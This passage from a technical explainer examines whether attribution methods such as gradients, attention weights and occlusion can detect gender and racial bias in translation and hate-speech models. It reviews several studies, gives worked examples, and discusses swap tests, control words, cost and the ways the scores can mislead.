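The worked example used one number for each word, but a real embedding has hundreds or thousands of components, and gradient methods give a score for each component. Suppose "she" has two components with scores of 0.5 and –0.5. Averaging the scores gives 0, which suggests that the pronoun had no effect, while taking the length of the score vector gives $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71$, which suggests a substantial effect.

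Averaging lets the two components cancel out, which may be exactly what happens in the model. The length has no sign and measures only how strongly the output responds to the word. Lengths also don't add up to the change in the output, so using them means giving up completeness. Wang and colleagues computed both versions of each gradient method for their hate speech study, and the lengths were much better at identifying biased predictions.

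Token scores also have to be combined into word scores. If a model splits a word into three tokens with scores of 0.1 each, adding them gives 0.3 and averaging gives 0.1. Adding favours long and rare words, which tend to have more tokens. When a comment contained several identity words, Wang and colleagues kept the score with the largest absolute value, so scores of 0.02 and –0.30 gave the comment –0.30. Adding or averaging the words' scores instead led to similar results.

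### Attention to the pronoun

Attention weights are the cheapest score because the model computes them anyway. When a network processes token $i$, each attention head assigns a weight to every token $j$ that it can draw on:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, come from the two tokens, and the weights for token $i$ add up to 1. The model already computes these weights, so a researcher only has to save them. But a weight doesn't show the direction of the effect or whether the information reached the output. There are also many weights, because each head has its own set, and TowerInstruct, the translation model from the earlier comparison of minimal pairs, has 1,024 heads.

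Manna and colleagues (2025) studied three dedicated translation models, measuring the attention from the profession word to the pronoun in pairs of sentences that the model had translated correctly. The sentences had about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word 1/13, or roughly 0.08. OPUS-MT had only one head well above that level, in an early layer, while the other two models had at least two in deeper layers. A few heads attended strongly to feminine pronouns, but attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more scattered, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART.

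This fits the idea that models write the masculine by default unless a signal prompts otherwise. But most of the correct pairs involved stereotypically female jobs, so "she" mostly matched the stereotype and "he" mostly went against it. The contrast in attention may have come from the stereotype rather than the pronoun.

Manna and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 and its two descendants. One head in layer 15 gave the feminine pronoun an average weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. When the model was writing the word for the other person in the sentence, the same head gave the pronoun at most 0.04, so it wasn't responding to pronouns in general. Yet most of the increase came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, and TowerBase was no better than Llama 2 at getting both sentences of a pair right. The study measured attention only in correctly translated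 pairs, so it can't show whether attention to the feminine pronoun is lower when the model gets the gender wrong, which someone using it to find errors would need to know.

To test whether the heads matter, a later study by the same group ranked the heads of three translation models by their attention to the pronoun, switched off the highest-ranked ones, and recorded how often the model's preference changed from the correct article to the wrong one. In TowerInstruct, switching off four heads flipped 74.3% of the feminine Italian articles to the masculine, but only 9.5% of the masculine ones to the feminine. TowerPlus, a newer model, was more robust. Switching off seven of its 672 heads flipped 27.2% of the feminine articles and 0.6% of the masculine ones. Spanish and French gave similar results. Switching off up to 20 heads at random left the probabilities largely unchanged.

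This is good evidence that high attention to "she" picks out heads that the model uses to produce feminine forms. Low attention to a pronoun doesn't show that the model doesn't use it, because Manna and colleagues ranked heads only by how directly they attend to the pronoun, and information can also travel through other tokens and heads. The results for the masculine are harder to interpret. The model may write *il* without relying on "he", or it may process the pronoun in a more distributed way that the ranking missed. TowerPlus had the highest minimal pair accuracy of any model tested, but it also used the masculine most often in sentences with "they", at about 90%. This suggests that "she" corrects a masculine default that remains in place.

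### Setting a threshold

None of the methods sets a threshold above which a word counts as influential. Manna and colleagues compared attention weights with a uniform distribution. Attanasio and colleagues compared the pronoun's scores in correct and incorrect translations. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, tried several rules on sentences that don't state the person's gender, so no single word was the obvious one to check.

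The researchers took 60 English sentences from real texts, each about one person, such as a writer or a consumer. OPUS-MT translated them into German and made the person male in 88.3% of cases. The researchers then wrote a version of each translation with the opposite gender and computed contrastive scores at the first token where the two versions differed, such as *der* and *die*. They rescaled the scores in each sentence to add up to 1 and dropped articles, punctuation and the word for the person. Dropping the word for the person kept the focus on context, but the study therefore cannot show how much that word itself influenced the choice of gender.

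In a sentence about a Scotch maker who wants to engage a consumer, the words with the highest scores for the consumer's gender were "scotch" (0.079), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052). Keeping only the top word selects "scotch". A fixed cut-off of 0.06 selects "scotch" and "maker". Keeping the highest-scoring words until they make up 20% of the sentence's total score selects all three.

To choose between the rules, Hackenbuchner and colleagues compared the selected words with those that 20 people had marked as affecting their impression of the person's gender. The 20% rule had the highest overlap, at 83.33%, compared with 81.67% for the top word alone and 78.72% for the best fixed cut-off. With only 60 sentences, these differences are too small to show that one rule is better than another.

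The high overlap is also partly due to a lenient criterion, which counted a word as a match if even one of the 20 annotators had marked it. Requiring two annotators lowered the overlap to 68.33%, and the annotators often disagreed with one another. The paper doesn't report the overlap for randomly chosen words, so it is hard to tell how much of it is due to chance.

The study is more informative about the kinds of words that influenced the model. Nouns made up 31% of these words and verbs 28.7%, whereas people most often marked proper nouns and adjectives. The model's words were mostly one grammatical link away from the person, but the words people marked were most often three links away. Some of the model's words made little sense as clues to gender, including numbers and words with an apostrophe that the software had failed to read. The model used the feminine in only 11.7% of the sentences,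 while most annotators saw a woman in a third of them.

### Cost and access

Wang and colleagues measured the computing resources each method needs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They used comments from their hate speech data and ran the methods on one type of high-end graphics processor.

| Method | Time per comment | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.11 s | 16.6 GB |
| Gradient | 0.24 s | 19.6 GB |
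| Shapley value (approximation) | 1.37 s | 20.0 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 1.78 s | 101.7 GB |
| Occlusion | 4.20 s | 15.6 GB |

At these rates, scoring 4,000 comments takes about 16 minutes with gradients and almost five hours with occlusion. Integrated gradients take a lot of computation because they need the gradient at many points along the line, and they were the only method that required two processors. Occlusion is slow because the model has to run again for each token it removes. A team that only wants the score for "she" needs just two runs per comment, one with the pronoun and one without. A swap test also takes two runs, so both methods can be among the fastest when the identity word is known. Gradients save time mainly when nobody knows beforehand which word matters.

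Outsiders can't compute gradients or attention weights for a closed model. Occlusion needs only output probabilities, but Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to get from a model running on one's own computer, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. If a service returns only text, an outsider can still send the same sentence many times, with and without the pronoun, and count the feminine translations. With 100 repetitions and a true probability of 0.73, the count will typically differ from the expected 73 by about four, so this method works for large effects but not subtle ones.

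Wang and colleagues left out models that reason step by step before answering because the scores went mainly to the model's own intermediate steps and not to the user's text. A model might write "the mechanic is a woman" in its reasoning and then translate accordingly. An attribution for *la* would assign most of the score to "woman" and little to "she", although the model wrote "woman" only because of the pronoun. Occlusion has the same flaw if the researcher removes the pronoun but keeps the old reasoning. The researcher has to let the model reason again from the altered sentence, several times, because the reasoning can vary between runs. The result describes the effect of "she" on the whole process, but does not show at which step the model used the information from the pronoun or lost that information.

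## Testing whether the score tracks the bias

If a low attribution score on "she" is a sign that the model overlooked the pronoun, the translations of low-scoring sentences should change least when "he" replaces "she". In hate speech detection, the verdicts with the highest scores on a word such as "Muslim" should change most when the comment mentions another group instead. A researcher can test both predictions by computing the score and the effect of the swap separately for the same outputs and checking whether they are positively correlated.

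### How to run the test

Wang and colleagues call the result the fairness correlation. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(u_i - \bar{u})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})^2}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on the identity word in comment $i$, and $u_i$ is the individual unfairness of the verdict. Suppose four comments have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and unfairness of 1, 5, 2 and 8 percentage points. The correlation is 0.73. The score is informative, but it puts the second and third comments in the wrong order.

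Researchers should compute the correlation separately for each group and each verdict. A model may rely on identity words more when it labels a comment hateful than when it labels one harmless. Hateful verdicts would then have higher scores and larger swap effects, and a pooled correlation would be high even if the score did not predict which hateful verdicts had larger swap effects.

The test also needs a control word unrelated to any group, such as "street" in a comment about Muslims. If the score on "street" also rises with unfairness, the method is picking up something about the whole comment. The control word should resemble the identity word in type and position, because attribution methods give higher scores to certain words and positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* reports that models with a strong bias towards certain words tended to have a weak bias towards certain positions,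 and vice versa, so a control that matches only the position could miss a bias towards certain words. Using many control words is safer than using one. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) takes a similar approach to evaluating explanations in general, comparing the highest-scoring words in a text with 50 random sets of the same size.

The swap test needs controls too, since a model's answer can change even when the input doesn't. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, ran the same 500 patient descriptions through Gemini 3 Flash twice to measure how often the answer changed. Its main swap changed both the patient's gender and first name, so it also tested each change alone. Replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", for instance, keeps the gender and race the same and should make no difference.

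Trying many attribution methods and reporting the best one makes that method look better than it is. The team therefore needs to test the chosen method again on new data, and separately on each model they want to use it for.

### The main test so far

Wang and colleagues took comments that mentioned race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish) from two collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is legitimate evidence of hate speech. They trained two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the comments, and prompted three larger ones (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) to answer yes or no. They computed scores with 16 variants of 11 attribution methods.

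For race, the researchers computed the correlation within each of the four combinations of group and verdict, then averaged the absolute values. The table gives results for race on Civil Comments, using models without debiasing. "Length" and "mean" are the two ways of reducing a word's many component scores to one number. KernelSHAP approximates the Shapley value.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
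| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Several methods detected biased verdicts on BERT, but no method did better on Qwen3-4B than on BERT, and most did much worse. The result for attention fell from 0.62 on BERT to 0.14 on Qwen3-4B, so validating it on BERT would not have justified relying on it for Qwen3-4B. The length of the gradient was among the best methods on Qwen3-4B, while its mean was nearly useless on both models. Wang and colleagues think the mean does badly because it has to capture the direction of a word's influence, whereas the length only has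 to capture the size.

The broad pattern held on Jigsaw and for the other models and types of bias. It also held in a small test on a different task, judging the sentiment of 1,000 tweets that mention men or women. The researchers also tried scoring only five pronouns, such as "he" and "her", while still measuring unfairness with the full list of 222 words for each gender. The correlations hardly changed, which suggests the score can be useful even without a complete list of identity words.

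Correlations were lower in models with little bias to detect, such as the version of BERT trained on extra comments with the groups swapped. When nearly all swap effects are close to zero, most of the remaining variation is likely to be noise, so a low correlation in such a model is weak evidence against the score.

### How much a correlation of 0.32 is worth

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. The scores from the best methods on Qwen3-4B account for about a tenth (0.32²) of the variance in unfairness within a group and verdict, compared with about 44% for the best method on BERT.

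This is compatible with the earlier result that unfairness averaged 5.02 points in the half of Qwen3-4B's verdicts with high gradient scores and 0.09 in the other half, because a score can be good at finding verdicts that hardly depend on the group and still be poor at ranking the rest. Most of the high-scoring verdicts might be unaffected by a swap while a few change by 50 points. The split also pooled both groups and both verdicts, so part of the contrast may come from differences between hateful and harmless verdicts. When Wang and colleagues reduced the score to "high" or "low", the correlation was only 0.194. A moderator could use such a score to set aside comments that need no second look, but not to find the single most biased verdict.

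Dropping the minus signs also makes the figures look better, because an average of absolute values is positive even for a score made of random numbers. With $n$ comments in each combination, the expected value for such a score is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.025 for 1,000 comments and 0.11 for 50. The 4,000 race comments give an average of 1,000 per combination, so KernelSHAP's 0.02 on Qwen3-4B is what chance alone would produce. The average also hides disagreement in direction. A method with a correlation of +0.3 for comments about Black people and –0.3 for comments about white people would get 0.3, although a high score would mean opposite things for the two groups. Still, in most cases the best methods' correlations were statistically significant in all of the combinations or all but one.

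Occlusion has another advantage because it closely resembles the swap test. Occlusion removes the identity word and the swap test replaces it, but both then subtract the model's new probability from its probability for the original comment. A high correlation between them is therefore unsurprising. The correlation of 0.50 for the length of the gradient on BERT is more informative, because computing a gradient doesn't involve changing the comment.

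Given this similarity, occlusion's 0.27 on Qwen3-4B is low. One reason may be that occlusion removes one word at a time, while the swap replaces every word for the group, so a comment that contains "Black" twice still mentions the group after occlusion. Another may be that a text with a gap is unlike anything the model saw in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the output then partly reflects how the model handles strange input rather than what the missing word contributed.

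### The missing control word

Wang and colleagues did not include a control word, so it is unclear whether the scores measure anything specific to identity words. A gradient score might only track how unsure the model is.

Suppose a model's probability for its verdict is $\sigma(z)$, as in the earlier worked example, and the identity word always adds 1 more to $z$ than the word for another group does. In a clear case, $z = 6$ and the probability is 0.998. Swapping in the other group's word lowers the probability by 0.004, and the identity word's gradient score is 0.002. In a borderline case, $z = 0.5$ and the probability is 0.62. The swap lowers it by 0.245, and the gradient score is 0.235. The score and the swap effect are both far larger in the borderline case, although the identity word adds the same amount to $z$ in both.

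Suppose "street" also contributes 1 to $z$. Its gradient is then 0.002 in the clear case and 0.235 in the borderline one, the same as for the identity word. The score on "street" would therefore correlate with unfairness just as well. A team could then skip the attributions and flag every verdict whose probability is close to 50%.

Two results suggest that this happens to some extent. Wang and colleagues tried normalising the scores, but the raw scores worked best. Normalising within a comment removes the comment's overall sensitivity, so raw scores should do better if that sensitivity helps to predict unfairness.

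The second result comes from an older study with something close to the missing control. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, asked people to judge whether 900 wrong predictions in each of two tasks looked biased by gender. One task was to guess someone's occupation from a short biography, and the other was to detect toxic comments. The researchers then tested which automatic measure best matched the human judgements. The correlations were as follows:

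| Measure | Occupation | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, all words weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Swap test | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Gradient, listed gender words only | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Gradient, words weighted by a learned gender model | 0.397 | 0.358 |

The score in the first row does not depend on which words concern gender, yet its correlation in the occupation task is 0.206, about three fifths of the correlation for the gender words. General sensitivity seems to explain part of the success of such scores, but not all of it. The comparison is only suggestive for current models, because the occupation classifier was a small network of an older type and the scores were compared with human opinion rather than a swap test. The people who judged the predictions agreed only moderately.

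The control would be easy to run on Wang and colleagues' data, since most attribution methods already score every word in the comment. If the identity word scores higher than most of the control words, the score is specific to identity. Otherwise, the model's confidence would probably serve the same purpose with less computation.

### Why the most faithful method may not be the best detector

Choosing an attribution method by its faithfulness would be convenient, since standard tests of faithfulness do not require a definition of bias. Wang and colleagues used two such tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after masking the highest-scoring words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. The researchers averaged each measure over several cut-offs, from the top 5% of words to the top 50%.

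Neither test identified the methods that were good at detecting bias. On BERT, a method called DecompX had the best comprehensiveness (16.08) but a fairness correlation of only 0.40. The absolute value of occlusion had the highest correlation (0.66), with a comprehensiveness of 0.79. On Qwen3-4B, the mean of integrated gradients had a higher comprehensiveness than the length of the gradient (14.21 against 12.30) but a lower fairness correlation (0.04 against 0.32).

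Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that faithfulness tests look at every word in the text, while the fairness correlation involves only the identity words, so a method can be right about most of a comment and wrong about the identity word. The second is that the tests mask words, whereas individual unfairness depends on how the prediction changes when one group is replaced with another. A model's prediction might change a lot when "Muslim" is masked because the sentence no longer makes sense, even if the model treats Muslims and Christians alike.

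Madsen and colleagues propose a definition of faithfulness that makes the second reason more precise. Under it, a score is faithful only with respect to a particular set of input changes, whose effects it must predict. A fairness audit needs a score that predicts the effects of swapping, and a score that predicts the effects of masking may not do that.

The faithfulness tests are also unreliable. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of words with the highest scores in a text and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often the top words preserved the model's prediction better than random words did. For attention scores from Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top words did better 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% of the time with replacement, which is worse than random. Across English tasks and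 models, 18 of 56 combinations did worse than random words with deletion. Wang and colleagues used only one kind of masking for each model and did not compare the results with those for random words, so some of the mismatch between faithfulness and bias detection may come from the faithfulness tests.

### Ranking whole models

For the ranking test, Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each small model and four of each larger one. One version in each set was the ordinary model, and the rest used debiasing methods or different prompts. They averaged the absolute score on identity words over a validation set, ranked the versions by that average, and compared the ranking with the individual unfairness of each version on a separate test set.

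The length of the gradient ranked the BERT versions well for race and religion, and occlusion ranked the Qwen3-4B versions well for gender and religion. But no interpretability method consistently matched the swap test, which was also better at picking out the fairest version.

The swap test had a built-in advantage because the researchers used its results on the validation set to predict its results on the test set. But a team choosing a model can use the swap test too, so this advantage doesn't help the case for attribution scores. The perfect ranking of the Qwen3-4B versions is less impressive than it sounds, because four models can be ordered in only 24 ways and a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

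The researchers suspect that debiasing could make the scores of different versions incomparable, and the worked example above shows one way this could happen. If a training method makes a model less confident overall, gradients on every word will rise, even if the model relies less on the identity word than before.

A 2026 study had more success in comparing models, using a different kind of score and a shared reference point. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, wanted to detect whether further training had made a model more biased. Their score compares sentences about a group with positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", and negative ones. Training changes a model's internal representations, so the researchers describe each sentence by how similar it is to 1,000 fixed sentences,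 which gives a list of numbers that they can compare across related models. The score is then

$$\Delta B = B_{\text{trained}} - B_{\text{original}}, \qquad B = \operatorname{mean}_s\big[\,d(s, N) - d(s, P)\,\big]$$

where $d(s, P)$ and $d(s, N)$ are the average distances from a sentence $s$ about the group to the positive and negative sentences. If the distances are 2.6 and 3.0 in the original model, $B$ is 0.4. If they are 2.8 and 2.7 after training, $B$ is –0.1 and $\Delta B$ is –0.5, which means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

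The researchers trained Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmless and harmful data, then blended the resulting models to get a range from safe to harmful. They compared $\Delta B$ with the change in the models' outputs in 18 settings, covering three models, three benchmarks and two training methods. The correlation was significant in 15 settings, and as strong as –0.84 (negative because a lower $\Delta B$ means more bias). It was weakest for Gemma, at –0.04 in one setting. The relationship also held in 21 Llama models that were trained separately instead of blended, with correlations from –0.38 to –0.87.

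On one benchmark, the researchers tested how well different scores separated Llama models that had become more biased from those that had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. $\Delta B$ reached 0.96 and an older score without the shared reference point reached 0.78, so the shared reference point seems to matter. But a measure of how far the model's representations had moved in any direction reached 0.86, so $\Delta B$ may separate the models largely because harmful training changes a model a great deal.

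This task was also easier than Wang and colleagues', because Jeliński and colleagues made some of their models much more harmful on purpose, while average individual unfairness for race across the four versions of Qwen3-4B ranged only from 2.02 to 3.18 points. $\Delta B$ also does not identify which groups the model treats worse, and part of it may reflect a change in how often the model refuses to answer. Computing $\Delta B$ takes about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the output benchmarks, so it is useful as a first check on many versions of one model, but Jeliński and colleagues recommend it only as a complement to testing outputs.

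### Asking a model or a person instead

A team could skip the attributions and ask the model whether its answer was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on the 4,000 race verdicts by Qwen3-4B. The model answered yes for only 86, all of which had labelled a comment toxic. These 86 had an average individual unfairness of 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so the verdicts the model flagged as biased were among its least biased.

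A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better as a judge. The 399 Qwen3-4B verdicts it flagged had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, against 2.35 for the others. The researchers also asked each model to name the five words that had most influenced the verdict, and counted the verdict as biased if the list included an identity word. Qwen3-4B's lists separated the verdicts moderately well (3.55 against 1.49 points), but the gradient score separated them much more clearly. These judges are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and the improvement from the smaller to the larger judge suggests that a current model might do better.

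People may be able to use attribution scores to judge whether a model is biased. In a small study, Wang and colleagues showed six annotators 48 comments with the words marked according to different attribution methods, and asked how much each verdict seemed to rely on racial bias. The annotators' ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.433 for the absolute value of occlusion and 0.402 for attention. The correlation was only 0.123 for the length of input × gradient, although the annotators found that method the easiest to interpret, so an explanation that people find easy to interpret may still be a poor guide to bias.

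With only 48 comments, chance could account for much of the difference between methods. The annotators also never rated bias without seeing scores, so the study can't show how much the scores helped. They may have had a fair idea of whether race played a part just from reading the comment and its verdict.

### When a direct test is enough

Wang and colleagues judge attribution scores against the swap test, which is easy to run when the identity word is known. The test also works on closed models. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran such tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, across ten kinds of decision such as hiring and lending. They compared pairs of cases that differed in one irrelevant detail and counted how often the decision changed.

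Changing a person's name or stated group changed the decision in 2.2% of cases on average. In control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, decisions changed about 5% of the time, so changing the name or group had no more effect than noise. Each model was tested on only about 100 such pairs, and a count of changed decisions misses smaller shifts in confidence, so the models may still have some bias. But with about two changed decisions per 100, an attribution score would have almost nothing to correlate with. Wang and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how well the scores would work on models like these.

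An interpretability score is more useful when no clean swap exists. For example, replacing "Muslim" in a comment about Ramadan can produce a strange sentence, and that strangeness might affect the model. A gradient on "Muslim" doesn't require a swap. But the score is hard to validate in these cases because the swap test doesn't work on them. The best available check is to validate the score on comments that do allow a swap and assume it works similarly on the others.

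A stronger reason is that some cues are unknown. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, proposed the gradient on a protected attribute as a measure of fairness, but warned that a model can ignore the attribute and still be unfair by using something that correlates with it. A swap test on the identity word would also miss this. Krishna and colleagues addressed the problem by training a second model to predict a person's gender from the text, then giving more weight to the words that model relied on, which included "social" and "architecture" as well as "she". This version matched human judgements better than the swap test or a list of gender words, but it needs data with gender labels and gets worse if the second model is biased.

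Medical records often omit the identity word. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mention the patient's race. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, to find the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black. In two Gemma 2 models, this feature responded to "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine and prison. A swap test would have found these associations only if someone had already suspected them.

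When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened this feature, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race, which is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of its bias. The experiment does not fully isolate race, because the feature also responded to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Strengthening it may therefore have made patients seem violent for reasons other than race.

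A score can also help locate the bias in a long text. For example, when a model treats the consumer in a sentence about Scotch whisky as a man, a researcher who wants to know why has no obvious word to swap. A single gradient computation scores every word, and the researcher can then test the few highest-scoring words directly by changing them and checking whether the output changes.

Most of these reasons don't apply to the sentence about the mechanic who won the lottery. The cue is known to be "she", replacing it with "he" gives a good sentence, and the effect on the choice between *la* and *el* is easy to measure. A team looking for sentences in which the pronoun has little effect on the model's choice could rank them by that effect, without computing an attribution score.

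## How the score can mislead

A high fairness correlation shows that a score tracks bias for one model and one collection of texts. The score can still fail in uses that the correlation did not test, such as comparing sentences about women with sentences about men.

### Comparing scores for women and men

If "she" has an average score of 0.6 in a translation model and "he" only 0.1, the model does not necessarily rely more on women's pronouns than on men's. In the earlier worked example, the probability of the feminine form was $\sigma(3a - 2b)$, with $a$ equal to 1 for "she" and –1 for "he". The pronoun's coefficient is 3 in both cases, yet its scores differ widely. Each score below is for the form that the pronoun favours, so the "he" column explains the probability of *el mecánico*.

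| Method | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.590 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.693 | 0.296 |
| Occlusion | 0.612 | 0.113 |
| Swap | 0.724 | 0.724 |

The model already expects a mechanic to be a man, so "he" only slightly raises the probability of an already likely answer. Explaining the difference between the two logits solves the problem here, because all three attribution methods then give both pronouns a score of 3. In a real network, this may solve only part of the problem, since a method can also explain predictions about one gender better than predictions about the other.

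Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in five language models in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They tested six methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, SHAP (which approximates the Shapley value) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of a text). Most of their texts came in pairs that differed only in gender words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". The models had to name the gender in two tasks, recognise a stereotype in a third, and predict reoffending from criminal records, rewritten as text, in a fourth.

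The researchers rated each explanation on seven measures: four of faithfulness, two of how few words the explanation singled out, and one of how much it changed after a slight change to the input. They ran everything five times, which gave 5,040 combinations of model, task, method, measure and run. Scores differed significantly between the two genders in 72.4% of these combinations, and in 54.8% the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers call considerable.

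If there were no real differences, about 5% of the combinations would still be significant by chance. But the 0.2 threshold is low. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a random explanation from the better-served gender has a better rating than one from the other gender about 56% of the time. The combinations also reuse the same models and sentences, so they are far from 5,040 independent pieces of evidence. The study shows that gaps in quality are common, but it doesn't show that they are usually large.

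The cause is harder to establish. Many of the sentence pairs came from a collection that *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) introduced to check attributions against a known answer. Only the gender words differ between versions of a sentence, so a correct explanation of the predicted gender should put its whole score on those words. Explanations of BERT came closer to this when the researchers also retrained its embeddings, and the researchers attribute the remaining asymmetries to biases from BERT's original training. The check is limited because it is based on the words a model should use, which may not be the words it does use. If BERT relied on a stereotyped word, a faithful explanation would highlight that word and the benchmark would count it as an error.

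To remove the effect of the original training, Dhaini and colleagues started BERT and GPT-2 from random parameters and trained them only on the balanced sentence pairs. More than 80% of runs still showed a significant gender difference, and the researchers conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to it.

A model trained on balanced data can still treat the genders differently. It can learn to detect feminine words and answer "male" whenever it finds none. Removing "she" would then change its answer but removing "he" would not, so even a perfect explanation would get different faithfulness ratings for the two genders. The study has a result consistent with this: for a given model, the faithfulness gap often favoured the same gender whichever method the researchers used. They take this as a sign that the model largely determines the direction of the gap.

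Other properties of the data can also widen the gap in explanation quality between groups. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, studied LIME on simulated data and census records. The gap grew when the model lacked a relevant variable, or when the same feature predicted different outcomes for different groups. In the simulations, it also grew when the training data covered only part of the disadvantaged group's range. They did not test language models.

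The largest model in Dhaini and colleagues' study, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3-4B, and it showed fewer gaps on several measures. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) found group differences in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but these were in the length, tone and wording of the explanations the models wrote for their decisions. It is unclear whether attribution scores for models that large have similar gaps.

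A team can catch the problem by comparing the score with the swap effect separately for each group. Equal correlations don't rule it out. Suppose a score of 0.1 goes with a swap effect of 5 percentage points for "she" and 20 for "he". Both groups could still have a correlation of 0.6, but a single cut-off at 0.1 would treat sentences with very different swap effects alike. The team should fit a separate line for each group or compare sentences only within a group, for example by ranking sentences about women on their "she" scores.

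### Preferences for certain words and positions

A method may also favour some words or positions regardless of what the model has learned. To isolate this bias, *Explanation Bias is a Product* trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT, ten times each, on generated sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One collection mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third shuffled a set of punctuation marks. As expected, the models predicted the labels no better than chance.

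The researchers then recorded which token in each of 1,000 test sequences had the highest score. If a method has no positional bias, the highest score should fall on each of the 20 positions equally often. The table shows how unevenly the highest scores were spread across positions, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. A method that always gave the highest score to the same position would get about 0.9.

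| Method | Words, BERT | Words, ModernBERT | Stops and commas, BERT | Stops and commas, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Average of six methods | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The gradient favoured particular positions most strongly. In ModernBERT's sequences of full stops and commas, it heavily favoured the first token. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but selected full stops more often than commas. Part of each preference may come from the model, since even a model that has learned nothing useful can respond more to its first token. But the methods gave different results for the same trained models, so the model can't be the only source.

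Position preferences were weaker when the texts contained something to learn. In a second experiment, the models had to recognise statements about causes, such as "because" clauses. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the researchers included all six orders. Both models solved the task almost perfectly. Without a position preference, the top-scoring word should fall equally often in each of the three sentences. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread on causal texts ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table because they cover three positions instead of 20.

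This pattern makes it harder to use low scores to find overlooked pronouns. If the model ignores "she", the pronoun contributes little to the output, so the method's preferences may account for much of the pronoun's score.

In the sentence about the mechanic who won the lottery, "mechanic" is the second word and "she" is the ninth of twelve. A method that scores early words too highly would make the profession look more influential than the pronoun even if both mattered equally. Ranking many such sentences by their scores on "she" is safer, because an error that affected every sentence equally would leave the order unchanged. But the pronoun's position varies with sentence length, so the ranking may partly reflect that position. A method that scores certain words too highly could also rank sentences with "she" differently from those with "her".

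The team has to measure this preference on its own model. It can't use the figures for BERT, because BERT processes a whole text at once, whereas most chatbots process text from left to right. One way to measure the preference is to reorder the sentence so that the pronoun is the second word: "Because she won the lottery, the mechanic gave the clerk a present." If the score changes a lot while the effect of swapping "she" for "he" stays the same, the score depends on position. The team needs to run the swap test on both versions because the new order may also change how the model interprets the pronoun.

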